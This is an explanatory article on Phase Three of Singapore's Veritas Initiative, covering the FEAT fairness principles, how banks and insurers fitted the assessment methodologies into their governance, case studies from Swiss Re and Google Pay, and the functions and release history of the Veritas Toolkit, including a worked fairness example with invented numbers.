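# Phase Three of Singapore's Veritas Initiative and What Became of Its Methods After 2023

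## What the Veritas consortium had built before Phase Three

The Veritas Initiative was meant to give banks and insurers a way to check whether their artificial intelligence meets the principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in November 2019. MAS also led the Veritas consortium, the group of financial institutions, technology firms and advisers that wrote the assessment methods and the software. The work came out in three phases. The third, which MAS released on 26 June 2023, consisted of pilots at seven institutions, new case studies and a second version of the software. It built on methods the consortium had written between 2020 and 2022.

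### Principles without a procedure

The four FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) predate Veritas. MAS drew them up with the financial industry and issued them on 12 November 2018. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2018) presented them as guidance for firms that sell financial products and services, and they have no legal force. The principles contain 14 statements, of which four concern fairness, two ethics, five accountability and three transparency. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on financial inclusion, prints them in full. All 14 apply to decisions that rest on an "AIDA system" (artificial intelligence and data analytics), the Veritas papers' term for whatever is being assessed.

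The fairness principles carry the labels F1 to F4. In substance they are:

- F1: AIDA-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify those decisions.
- F2: The firm can justify its use of personal attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, as inputs to a decision.
- F3: The firm regularly reviews and validates its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to keep unintentional bias to a minimum.
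- F4: The firm regularly reviews the decisions themselves, to see that models behave as it designed and intended them to.

A bank trying to comply with F1 will soon struggle to decide when a disadvantage counts as systematic and what would justify it. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) explains that designers had principles and many fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outcomes or errors between groups of people, but little to connect the two. McCalman was a member of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body that helped write the first Veritas methodology. Each metric reflects a different idea of fairness. McCalman compares this to hiring, where gender quotas and blind recruitment both have serious defenders but produce different hires. At the start of the work, MAS asked "what is the bank to actually do?" if society demands that its AI be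 fair, according to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022).

The traditional way to make a model fair was to leave gender, ethnicity and similar attributes out of the data. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, calls that approach largely obsolete because a modern model can reconstruct the missing attributes from correlated variables. It also explains why no single metric can replace that approach. Some metrics compare outcomes between groups, others compare error rates, and others compare how reliable the model's decisions are for each group. When the groups differ in underlying risk, no model can satisfy all three kinds of metric at once, so someone has to choose among them, and F1 to F4 give no guidance on how to do so.

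### Two phases, 2019 to 2022

When the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2019) announced Veritas on 13 November 2019, the consortium had 17 members: MAS, the state-backed investor SGInnovate, the professional services firm EY and 14 financial institutions. The consortium planned to create open-source tools, starting with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection.

Phase One covered only the fairness principles and only two uses. As finews.asia reported at the time, United Overseas Bank (UOB) and the AI company Element AI worked on credit risk scoring, while HSBC, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and the Gradient Institute worked on customer marketing. The phase ended on 6 January 2021, when the consortium had 25 members. According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021),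 the phase produced two white papers, one on the method and one on the case studies, and open-source code for both uses.

Phase Two extended the method to the other principles and to insurance. On 4 February 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2022) released five white papers by a consortium of 27 industry players. They contained a revised fairness methodology, new methodologies for ethics and accountability and for transparency, a set of case studies, and a checklist for institutions to work through as they develop a system. Four teams had divided the labour:

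- The reinsurer Swiss Re and the consultancy Accenture revised the fairness assessment and tried it on life insurance underwriting.
- UOB, the insurer AXA and Accenture wrote the ethics and accountability assessment and tried it on customer marketing and insurance fraud detection.
- Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera wrote the transparency assessment and tried it on credit scoring and customer marketing.
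- Accenture and Bank of China built version 1.0 of the Veritas Toolkit, the software that calculates the fairness metrics and displays the results.

The software lagged behind the papers. Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a presentation by an official in MAS's AI Development Office, listed source code for both fairness and transparency among the deliverables of Phase Two. But the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners noted in *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* that version 1.0 of the toolkit covered only fairness. Institutions had to carry out the other assessments by hand until the next release.

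### How a fairness assessment works

The fairness assessment is the oldest and most detailed of the Veritas methods. In Phase One, it consisted of 18 questions with long accompanying guidance. The people who design, build and run a system write the answers, and an independent assessor then judges how far the system conforms to the principles. According to Li's slides, the team defines the scope, adapts the questions to the system, gathers information, chooses its metrics and justifies that choice in writing. It then completes the analysis as a self-assessment report, addresses comments from colleagues, and reports the results externally.

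The consortium declined to prescribe a metric. Instead, each system's owners must state what they think fairness requires of that system and produce evidence that it meets their standard. McCalman calls this staking a claim. It separates the value question of what would be fair from the factual question of whether the system does what its owners said it should, so an outside expert can answer the second without settling the first. An obvious weakness is that an institution can pick an undemanding objective and pass. McCalman's remedy is for the institution to share parts of the assessment with customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public, who can then dispute the objective. Institutions were not obliged to do so. In *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, written for the Singapore law firm CNPLaw, Jamieson and Lai (2021) point out that the methodology imposes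 no mandatory duties.

The methodology recommends matching the amount of assessment to a model's risk, because a large bank may run hundreds of models and could not fully assess each one. Banks would sort models into risk categories using factors such as complexity, autonomy, the damage a model's mistakes can do and the number of people it affects. A model that only informs internal research might be exempt.

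The questions fall into five parts, lettered A to E. In Phase Two, the consortium rearranged them to follow the life cycle of a system, from design through data preparation and model building to deployment. *Responsible AI trade-offs in Insurance* (Baldassarre, 2023), a presentation by a data scientist at Swiss Re, shows 13 questions specific to fairness and four general ones in the new arrangement. Swiss Re's underwriting case from Phase Two is a convenient example to follow through the five parts because it includes a test that the model failed.

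In **Part A**, which belongs to the design stage, the team describes the system's objectives and context. It writes down the system's commercial purpose, whom the system affects, and what harms and benefits it could bring them, then derives a fairness objective from these. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to decide which existing customers to offer life insurance with simplified underwriting, meaning a shorter check of their risk. The harm is that some customers who qualify for the shorter check do not get the offer. The insurer aims to keep this error from differing by more than 20% between subgroups.

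In Part B, the team examines its data and models for unintended bias, first while preparing the data and then while building the model. Baldassarre gives an example of each. If few past car-loan customers were women, a model trained on those records will represent women badly, and the team can give their records more weight. If a bank uses one fraud model for new and long-standing customers, the model may fit neither group, and two separate models may do better. Bias can also enter before the team collects any data. A product that a bank sells only online shuts out people with poor digital skills, and the bank can fix this by adding a second sales channel.

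**Part C: measure disadvantage.** Once there is a model to test, the team turns its objective into a metric. The insurer chose the false negative rate, the share of eligible customers whom the model wrongly passes over, and calculated the ratio of this rate between groups. In a hypothetical example, a model that misses 10% of eligible women and 13% of eligible men has a ratio of 1.3 and fails a 20% limit. It would also fail with rates of 1% and 1.3%, although far fewer people would be wrongly passed over, so the ratio should be read alongside the rates. The 20% limit comes from the Four-Fifths Rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law for comparing the rates at which employers select people from different groups. The insurer applied it to error rates instead, and the figure is a convention in both settings.

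On Swiss Re's synthetic data, the model passed for ethnicity but failed for gender, disadvantaging men with a similar level of actuarial risk to women. The insurer then set a separate cut-off score for each gender, which brought the ratio within the limit. Baldassarre reports that the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on eligible and on ineligible customers) fell only slightly and stayed above the insurer's minimum.

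Most standard metrics treat every instance of a harm as equally large, but McCalman objects that cancelling a credit card does far more harm to a customer in financial difficulty than to a rich one. For a simulated loan-marketing system, the Gradient Institute and its partners measured both who received an offer and how far the marketing raised the default rate above that of walk-in customers, overall and for groups at particular risk. They did so on the principle that whoever persuades a person to borrow shares responsibility for what the loan does to them.

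**Part D** puts F2 into practice by having firms justify their use of personal attributes before deployment, alongside the checks on data and model. The insurer has to justify its separate cut-offs, for example, because they can give a man and a woman with the same score different answers. Ignoring the attribute may be worse. Jamieson and Lai describe HSBC's simulated study of marketing for unsecured loans, in which foreign nationals had historically had a lower approval rate. Their rejection rate was higher when the system ignored nationality, and the study justified keeping nationality in for that reason. Firms also need to know who belongs to each group before they can compare groups. Swiss Re lists the conflict between fairness testing and data minimisation, the privacy rule that firms should hold no more personal data than they need, among the matters on which it wanted more clarity.

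**Part E: examine system monitoring and review.** This part covers the period after launch and addresses F3 and F4. In the HSBC study, it involved analysing the system before each marketing campaign for any marked shift in its parameters, monitoring its output during the campaign, and having senior management review the results afterwards.

### Ethics, accountability and transparency

In the ethics and accountability assessment, an institution checks whether its systems meet its own code of conduct and the standard it would apply to a human decision-maker. It also checks who approved the systems, whether management and the board know they are in use, who answers for models from outside suppliers, and how customers can appeal decisions. Institutions already handled most of this through qualitative review. MAS described the new element as a framework for also measuring ethical practices quantitatively.

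The transparency assessment helps an institution decide whether it needs to explain a model's predictions, to whom, and in how much detail. Baldassarre separates two audiences. Staff and regulators need internal transparency, which includes a record of each model's scope and training data and a way to find out why it makes its decisions. Customers need to know that the firm uses AI and, if they ask, the reasons for the decision in their case. A useful way to answer them is with a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, an insurer might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved cover for $1,000 less. However, very detailed answers can expose the firm's intellectual property or teach applicants to game the model.

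### The task for the third phase

By early 2022 the consortium had a method for every FEAT principle but little public evidence that the methods worked in a functioning bank. The published case studies of Phase One used synthetic or open data for confidentiality, as did Swiss Re's underwriting case in Phase Two. A full assessment discloses a system's aims, performance and customer profiles, which competitors would like to see. Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* (2021) does mention trials on production systems at two large banks while the first methodology was still in development. Jamieson and Lai still considered it an open question how the fairness principles would perform outside simulations.

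Banks already review their models for financial risk, and the consortium intended its assessment questions to fit into those reviews. It left open how to do this, because institutions organise their reviews differently.

MAS took up both matters when it set the task for the next phase in February 2022. The consortium would develop additional use cases and run pilots with selected members to integrate the methodologies into their existing governance frameworks. By the time MAS announced the results in June 2023, the consortium had grown again, to 31 industry players (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2023).

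## The pilots at seven institutions and the two new case studies

Six banks (BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) and one insurer, Singapore Life (Singlife), ran the integration pilots. Each fitted the Veritas assessment methodology into its existing governance. The consortium published their lessons in a white paper. In its sustainability report for 2023, DBS gives the title as *From Methodologies to Integration* and describes the paper as an overview of practical challenges and lessons learned. Of the two new case studies, Swiss Re supplied the one on insurance underwriting and Google the one on payment fraud.

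### Fitting the questions into existing controls

A new model at a large bank must already pass several reviews. Lawyers and data-protection staff check whether the bank may use the data, a risk team validates the model, and some banks also hold an ethics review. If a bank added the Veritas questions as a separate review, staff would answer many of them twice. Integration means identifying the questions that existing controls don't cover and deciding which systems need the full assessment.

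DBS has published the most about its own arrangements. Its three controls are each framed as a question. "Can we use it?" applies to all data and covers law, privacy, quality and security. "Should we use it?" applies to each proposed use of data, which must be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable (the bank's PURE framework). "How we use it?" applies only where a model is involved and covers testing, validation, documentation and monitoring.

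Much of the Veritas fairness assessment would fit into these controls. The opening questions about whom a system affects and how it could harm them belong in the PURE review, and the checks on data and monitoring after launch belong in model governance. The step most likely to be missing is measuring disadvantage, because a risk team can validate a model's overall accuracy without comparing its errors for men and women.

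DBS also reports that in 2023 it introduced stronger fairness controls for its higher-materiality models, those whose failure would matter most, drawing on the FEAT and Veritas guidance and software. It also wrote monitoring requirements that cover accuracy, stability of outputs, data quality, fairness and data drift (a change in the incoming data over time). The bank planned to apply these first to higher-materiality models and to all new models in 2024. A new line for reporting data-related risks to the board's risk committee was due to start the same year. DBS credits Veritas only with helping to shape the fairness controls. The PURE framework is older than any Veritas methodology. *DBS's Responsible AI and Data Use Framework* (2025), a profile of the bank by the research firm Celent, dates it to 2019.

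UOB's controls are similar. UOB's *Data Ethics* describes a procedure that the bank wrote to support the FEAT principles, under which high-materiality models are independently validated. Alvin Eng, UOB's head of enterprise AI, gave more detail in 2025 in The Asian Banker's *UOB strengthens responsible AI governance for enterprise deployment*. The bank includes its AI rules in its general framework for model risk. Issues go first to an internal council on AI ethics and models, then to a data and AI committee, and then to the operational risk committee. Every model has an owner from the business side, and its reviewer must be independent of the person who built it.

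UOB also monitors fairness metrics after launch, with automatic alerts. Eng named two of these metrics. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, and equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who qualify. UOB does not attribute these controls to the pilot. They are consistent with a successful pilot, but a bank that had helped write the ethics and accountability assessment might have built them anyway.

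The visible work at OCBC was on the software. iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit* reported in September 2022 that the bank had connected the Veritas Toolkit to its data scientists' model-building tools and made the fairness calculations faster. This integration is narrower than the governance pilots, but it is useful because developers can test fairness while they are still choosing between models, when problems are much easier to fix than just before launch.

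The Monetary Authority of Singapore did not break down its June 2023 summary by institution. BNY Mellon, HSBC, Singlife and Standard Chartered therefore appear in it only as participants and as joint sources of three lessons.

### Three lessons from the pilots

One lesson was that an institution needs a consistent and robust framework for responsible AI across the countries where it operates. HSBC and Standard Chartered each operate in dozens of markets, and a model built by one team may serve customers in several of them. With a separate framework for each country, staff would assess the same model repeatedly, to different standards. When HSBC joined the consortium, its group chief data officer, Rakshit Kapoor, also expected that developing the methods with MAS would help the bank engage with other regulators around the world.

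A common framework cannot produce the same answers everywhere, however, because the law differs. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2024) notes that the European Union and several American states forbid insurers to set car insurance rates by gender, even where the data show real differences in outcomes. An insurer's justification for using gender could therefore be sound in one country and unusable in another. The insurer can still standardise the questions, who must answer them and who signs off. Swiss Re had already said that the industry and its regulators needed more clarity on how to assess fairness across borders.

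The institutions also stressed that governance should be proportionate to the risk of each use. A large bank would struggle to assess every model in full. According to Celent, DBS had more than 800 AI and machine-learning models by 2025. The fairness assessment has 17 questions, so completing it for all of them would take at least 13,600 written answers. The questions on ethics, accountability and transparency would add more. Swiss Re points out that consumers ultimately pay for assessments. Baldassarre lists the costs as people and tools, training, extra procedure, and the difficulty of changing how staff work. He also describes a trade-off between how complete an assessment is and how widely teams adopt it.

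The pilots confirmed the principle of proportionality, which was already part of the Phase One methodology. Its weak point is the initial risk ranking, because the institution does the ranking itself and every later step depends on it. In Phase One, the Gradient Institute and its partners thought it necessary to measure how much loan marketing raised the default rate among the people it reached. A marketing model can look harmless because it doesn't turn anyone down, and a bank that ranked it as low-risk for that reason might never have checked for this effect.

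The remaining lesson concerned responsible AI practices and training for new AI professionals. Veritas leaves the choice of objective, metric and tolerance to the team that owns the system. A data scientist may be able to calculate a dozen fairness metrics without knowing how to defend one of them to a risk committee. DBS responded by giving its data science teams more fairness training and including a PURE component in the curriculum for everyone who joins the bank. It also reports that 26,000 employees completed more than 36,000 training modules in 2023, but those modules cover data management generally, and completion figures do not measure whether employees have become better at assessing models.

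### Who took part and what they reported

In February 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced that "selected" members would run the pilots, but it did not give the criteria. Selection was normal practice in Veritas. HSBC (2021) described itself as one of two banks the consortium had selected for Phase One, and Swiss Re thanked MAS for choosing it to lead the fairness work in Phase Two.

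Most of the seven institutions already knew the methods well when the pilots began. HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB had helped to write them, and those three and BNY Mellon had supported the development of the first toolkit. DBS had taken part since the beginning, and OCBC had joined in Phase Two. These institutions had experienced staff and some stake in the methods' success, so their experience is a poor guide to how a small insurer would fare with only the white papers and no prior experience.

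The MAS release also gives no figures for cost, staff time, or the number of systems that institutions assessed or found inadequate. It gives no example of a bank that changed or withdrew a model because of a pilot. The three lessons are the institutions' own conclusions about their work. They are good evidence that large, well-prepared firms can fit Veritas into their governance, and of where those firms think the effort should go. To find out whether customers received fairer decisions, someone, preferably the independent assessor the methodology provides for, would have to compare the same systems before and after.

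There is still a reasonable case for pooling the lessons of the seven institutions. A bank that published a failed fairness test on a live credit model would give its customers grounds for complaint and inform its competitors, so few banks would volunteer if they had to publish their results. Pooling meant the consortium could learn from real committees and approval processes, which no synthetic dataset can imitate, without exposing any one institution's problems.

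Individual results might also mislead. The French banking and insurance supervisor argues in a discussion paper by Chhun and colleagues (ACPR, 2026) that nobody can fully standardise the choice of metrics, thresholds and bias corrections, which have to suit the context, data and objectives, in proportion to risk. If so, a table of fairness scores from the seven institutions would compare scores that measure different things. But this argument applies only to the results for particular models. The seven institutions could still publish the total number of hours, assessments and changed models without identifying anyone.

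### Swiss Re on explaining an underwriting decision

Swiss Re's new case study assessed the transparency of its predictive underwriting model. The company had tested a model of this kind for fairness in Phase Two. The Monetary Authority of Singapore reports that Swiss Re noted the additional value transparency could bring to both customers and insurers. In a talk the same year, Baldassarre described a way to provide such transparency, using an invented motorist called Andrea as the example.

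The insurer starts with internal transparency. Staff record each system's scope, purpose and data on a model card and analyse how the model reaches its decisions. The insurer then draws on the card and the analysis for anything it tells customers.

External transparency can be proactive, as when a firm announces that it uses AI, or reactive, as when it explains one decision to one person. If the model in the Phase Two underwriting case wrongly left a customer out of a simplified offer, that customer would receive no refusal to ask about, so only proactive communication could reach them.

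For someone who does ask, Baldassarre recommends a counterfactual. To find one, the insurer looks for a similar application that falls on the other side of the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and rejection. Andrea might get cover by insuring a smaller sum, or by taking an emergency driving course. Since many altered applications would succeed, Baldassarre gives five criteria for choosing a helpful one:

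- **Validity:** the change really does reverse the decision. Taking $50 off the sum insured may not.
- **Actionability:** the applicant can make the change. Andrea cannot become five years older.
- **Proximity:** the change is as small as possible. Andrea should not have to drive 10,000 fewer miles a year if a smaller cut would do.
- **Sparsity:** the applicant has to change few things. A new car, less cover, different driving habits and a course would be too many.
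- **Privacy:** the advice does not leak another customer's data, for example by holding up that customer's profile as a model.

These criteria can conflict with other aims. The smaller the suggested change, the more exactly it reveals where the boundary lies, which helps anyone who wants to game the model. A driving course that improves Andrea's score benefits the insurer only if it also makes Andrea a safer driver. Useful suggestions are even harder to find in life insurance, because applicants cannot change their age or medical history, and often the only practical advice would be to buy less cover.

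Unlike this assessment, which relies on a judgement about explanations, the Phase Two fairness test had a numerical pass mark. It set a 20% limit on differences in false negative rates, which the model met only after the insurer set separate cut-off scores for men and women. Even so, the result depends heavily on how the insurer frames the question. PartnerRe, another reinsurer, warns that such metrics can differ between acceptances and declines, and that where a cut-off is set can change the conclusion.

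Swiss Re's hypothetical insurer chose the more demanding test by applying the Four-Fifths Rule to error rates instead of selection rates. As the earlier example showed, a model that misses 10% of eligible women and 13% of eligible men fails this test. The same model makes offers to 90% of eligible women and 87% of eligible men, a ratio of 0.97, so it would easily pass a test based on selection rates.

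PartnerRe also cautions that group metrics make it hard to tell bias from a real difference in risk. Swiss Re partly addressed this problem by comparing men and women at similar levels of actuarial risk. Its data were synthetic, so the small loss of accuracy from the separate cut-offs may not match the loss in a live model. At the time, Swiss Re had helped insurers in South East Asia put four similar models into production.

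### Google Pay's fraud detection in India

According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Google applied the methodologies outside banking and insurance, to the system Google Pay uses to detect fraudulent payments in India. MAS did not report which metrics Google used or what it found, but fraud detection differs from underwriting in ways that would affect almost every part of the assessment.

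The choice of metric depends on which harm a team wants to measure. A fraud that the system misses costs the user money, while a legitimate payment flagged by mistake may stop someone from paying a bill. To see whether the second harm falls unevenly, a team would compare false positive rates, the share of legitimate payments that the system flags in each group. Swiss Re's metric, the false negative rate, would measure only the frauds that the system missed. The team would also need data on users' gender or ethnicity, which a payment app may have had no other reason to collect.

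Bias in the data would also be hard to examine. Google's *Enabling world-class safety while scaling India's digital payments*, a separate account of the service, lists the outside sources the service combines, including fraud and chargeback records from the national payments operator, data from a cybercrime helpline, police reports and a risk indicator from the telecommunications department. Some of these depend on victims reporting fraud. If people in some regions or age groups seldom do, a model that learns from the reports may protect them less well. Google also does not control how the other bodies gather their data.

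Explanations are riskier here than in insurance, because a counterfactual that shows an honest user how to get a payment through would show a fraudster the same thing. A payment company therefore has good reason to keep its public explanations general and rely more on internal records and a quick way for users to challenge a blocked payment.

Google also mapped its AI principles, processes and practices against the FEAT methodologies, much as the seven institutions had done with their governance. Mapping processes and practices is a stricter test than mapping principles, because the company has to find a measurement, approval or monitoring record that answers each Veritas question. Most companies' AI principles already mention fairness and accountability somewhere. MAS's summary does not mention any question for which Google lacked such a record.

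## How Veritas Toolkit 2.0 works and where the software went

The Veritas Toolkit calculates how often a model is wrong about each group, which a team has to know to complete the fairness assessment. According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Accenture and Bank of China were the main developers of both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Four of the seven pilot institutions (BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB) helped to test version 2.0.

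Version 1.0 calculated fairness metrics, weighed them against a model's performance and measured the influence of personal attributes. Version 2.0 added more tutorials and functions meant to find the source of a disparity, reduce it and explain the model's predictions. Version 1.0 covered credit scoring and loan marketing. Version 2.0 added insurance underwriting, support for models that choose among more than two outcomes or predict a quantity, and a guide to setting up a new use case. MAS called it the first responsible AI toolkit developed specifically for finance. Many of its metrics are standard and available in general-purpose software, so the ready-made financial use cases are its most distinctive part.

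### The credit-scoring demonstration

PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, the package's page on the main public index of Python software, demonstrates the toolkit on a model that predicts whether customers will repay a loan. The user supplies the trained model, its training data, its predictions for a set of test customers and the true outcomes for those customers. The user also names the groups to compare, here by sex and by marital status, and marks one group in each pair as privileged, which makes it the reference group.

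The demonstration reads the predictions from a stored file but trains the model again, because the transparency analysis needs a working model. Anyone who copies this approach should check that the stored predictions match the newly trained model. If they don't, the fairness results and the explanations will describe different models.

The demonstration then sets the fairness threshold at 80 and uses accuracy to measure performance. It sets the fairness "concern" to eligible, the "priority" to benefit and the "impact" to normal. It does not name a fairness metric, so the software picks the main one automatically, presumably based on those three settings.

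The user can then run seven functions:

- `evaluate` calculates all the performance and fairness metrics, shows them in a table or an interactive display, and highlights the main ones.
- `tradeoff` computes the trade-off between performance and fairness, so that a team can see what a smaller disparity would cost.
- `feature_importance` leaves out one protected attribute at a time and measures what changes. If the model performs just as well without a customer's sex, the bank will struggle to justify using it.
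- `root_cause` measures how much each variable contributes to the bias. Length of employment, for example, could produce a gap between men and women even in a model that has no data on sex.
- `mitigate` offers three remedies. Reweighing makes some training records count for more than others. Correlation removal takes out of the other variables the information they carry about a protected attribute. The threshold method gives each group its own cut-off score.
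- `explain` runs the transparency analysis.
- `compile` runs any function that the user has skipped and saves all the results in one file.

Version 1.0 had only `evaluate`, `tradeoff`, `feature_importance` and `compile`. Two of the three remedies, reweighing and correlation removal, change the training data, so the team must retrain the model and test it again. The third, separate cut-offs, leaves the model unchanged, so it is the quickest to try.

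The transparency analysis has four parts. A global analysis ranks the variables that matter most across all customers, and a local analysis does the same for a single customer. Partial dependence analysis shows how the average prediction changes as one variable changes, in this case the customer's credit limit. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values among the customers and measures how much worse the model performs.

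The toolkit's PyPI page does not list counterfactuals, which Baldassarre recommended for answering rejected applicants. A local analysis can show that a low income counted against someone, but it does not calculate how much more income would have been enough. A bank that wants to tell applicants this needs another tool.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank lends to applicants who score at least 600. Group A has 1,000 applicants and Group B has 500, and 80% of each group would repay. The last column shows what happens if the bank lowers the cut-off for Group B alone.

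| | Group A, cut-off 600 | Group B, cut-off 600 | Group B, cut-off 580 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, refused | 80 | 60 | 44 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, approved | 60 | 25 | 33 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 25% | 33% |

A false negative here is an applicant the bank refuses who would have repaid. With the same cut-off for everyone, the false negative rate is 80 ÷ 800 = 10% in Group A and 60 ÷ 400 = 15% in Group B. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A 20% tolerance, like the one in Swiss Re's underwriting case, allows a ratio of at most 1.2, so the model fails.

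The bank then lowers Group B's cut-off to 580 and approves 24 more people, of whom 16 will repay and 8 will default. Group B's false negative rate falls to 11%, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the model passes. The false positive rate, here the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, rises from 25% to 33%.

Overall accuracy rises from 85.0% to 85.5% because the 16 corrected refusals outnumber the 8 new bad loans. But accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000, the change brings in $16,000 and loses $40,000. Eight more people end up with a debt they cannot repay. A team that looked only at accuracy and the false negative ratio would see both improve and miss the harm to the bank and these borrowers.

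### What a threshold of 80 means

The 80 in the demonstration looks like the same 20% tolerance, but PyPI's page does not explain how the software applies it. The most natural reading is the Four-Fifths Rule, under which one group's rate must be at least 80% of the other's. But the demonstration on the page for version 1.0 gives a threshold of 0.43, with equal opportunity as the metric. A minimum ratio of 43% would be strangely lax, so 0.43 may be a limit on something else, such as the difference between two rates.

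The result of a ratio test can also depend on which group's rate is the divisor. Suppose the bank in the example refused 49 of Group B's good applicants, a rate of 12.25%. Dividing that rate by Group A's 10% gives 1.225, which fails an upper limit of 1.2, but dividing Group A's rate by Group B's gives 0.82, which passes a lower limit of 0.8.

The choice of metric matters far more, as it did in Swiss Re's case. The original cut-off approves 90% of one group's applicants who would repay and 85% of the other's. That is a ratio of 0.94 on equal opportunity, so the model that failed on false negatives would pass. A bank that enters 80 and lets the software choose the metric should check which test it has run before it reports a pass.

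Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the general-purpose fairness toolkit, gives another reason to use the Four-Fifths Rule with care. It warns that common usage is not always correct and discusses one very common misuse under the heading of this rule.

### What the software cannot decide

The software compares only the groups that the user enters, which in the demonstration are defined by sex and marital status. If the bank holds no data on ethnicity or disability, the results will not show any disparity for either, however large it is.

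Software also cannot determine which metric fits. McCalman notes that when a team derives a metric from its system's harms and benefits, the result may be one that nobody has used before. Users can add their own metrics to Version 2.0, and its tutorials show them how. But the automatic choice makes it easy to skip this reasoning, which an independent assessor would need to read. A team can still use the automatic metric as a starting point if it then defends the choice in writing.

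The hardest judgement is whether a disparity is justified. In the worked example, the bank must decide whether 16 fair approvals are worth 8 defaults. McCalman describes weighing the harm of wrongly denying a loan against the benefit of granting one as an unsolved ethical problem. The `root_cause` function might show that income accounts for most of the gap between two groups. The bank would still have to argue that income is a legitimate reason for the gap, and a critic could reply that the incomes reflect past discrimination.

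Microsoft (2020) acknowledged this limit in a white paper on the use of Fairlearn, a comparable toolkit, in financial services. It wrote that no toolkit will "solve" fairness in all AI systems, but that toolkits are useful if they are precise and targeted, and if firms embed them in a broader framework for managing risk. The four banks that tested version 2.0 could do this because they were all also fitting the Veritas methodology into their governance.

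### Ethics and accountability

The Monetary Authority of Singapore announced that version 2.0 includes assessment methodologies for ethics, accountability and transparency, and an improved one for fairness. But the Python package's PyPI page describes it as a diagnosis tool for fairness and transparency only, and none of the seven functions tests ethics or accountability.

The two descriptions are compatible if "toolkit" means more than the Python package. MAS directed readers to the project's general GitHub page, which can hold several pieces of software. The subject matter also suggests a division between measurements and written answers. A program can calculate an error rate from a table of predictions, but people have to record in writing who approved the model. Software can present such questions in a questionnaire and store the answers for an audit, but this does not test the model.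 A bank that has run only the Python package has therefore covered the measurable parts of two of the four principles.

### Releases and planned integrations

piwheels' *veritastool*, a release history on another package index, dates version 1.0 to 22 October 2021, more than three months before MAS announced it. Fourteen small updates followed by May 2022. Version 2.0.0 came out on 31 March 2023 and version 2.0.2 on 26 April 2023, and piwheels lists nothing later. The last listed release of the original package is thus two months older than the public launch of version 2.0.

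Software can remain useful for years without an update, especially when it calculates ratios whose definitions do not change. The risk is that the other packages it depends on keep changing. PyPI's page for version 2.0.2 mentions Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10, so a bank using a later version of Python would have to check for itself that the toolkit still works.

MAS had expected much of the software's spread to come through commercial products. In June 2023 it said it had worked with AI suppliers, such as IBM and SAS, to integrate the toolkit with their products for financial customers. This was sensible because a bank that already builds models in a supplier's system could run the fairness tests there without installing anything. However, the announcement did not name the products or give a release date, and it is weak evidence that any bank received the integration.

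### The AI Verify plugin

The toolkit's integration with AI Verify, Singapore's general-purpose AI testing framework and software, is better documented. By February 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission to bring the toolkit into the country's general testing framework.

AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, the plugin's page on PyPI, lists three developers: AI Verify, MAS Veritas and Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The plugin keeps the seven functions and the same credit-scoring demonstration, including the unexplained threshold of 80. The main change is that the plugin saves results in a format that fits AI Verify's platform, while the original package used its own format. The plugin can also convert old Veritas files, so a bank can keep its earlier assessments alongside new ones without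 repeating them.

Once a team has settled its parameters, it can also run the plugin with a single typed command, which makes it easier to repeat a test whenever the model changes. The example command selects the regression use case (for predicting a quantity) for a model it labels as classification, so it needs checking before anyone copies it. The plugin's list of tutorials omits the two that show users how to add their own metrics, one of which also shows how to test a model written outside Python. The functions may still exist, but a team that wants to follow McCalman's approach has less help.

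The plugin's page has no release date, but other records place its launch between February and May 2025, about two years after the last listed release of the original package. AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* describes an event in Singapore where the foundation, MAS and Resaro officially launched the integration. Speakers there shared early findings from a pilot scheme for testing generative AI. OECD's *Veritas Initiative*, an entry in a database of AI policies, says the pilot began in February 2025, and a stored copy of the foundation's account dates from 31 May 2025. That account described the public release as "upcoming", so the general public may have had to wait longer.

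At the event, Resaro's Timothy Lin demonstrated a set-up that took two lines of code and under two minutes, compared with 15 minutes before. This is more convenient for developers but makes little difference to a bank, which must also agree on a fairness objective and defend it to a risk committee. The wider choice of tests is probably more valuable. AI Verify adds governance checklists and tests of robustness, or how well a model performs on unusual or altered inputs. Users can install the parts separately.

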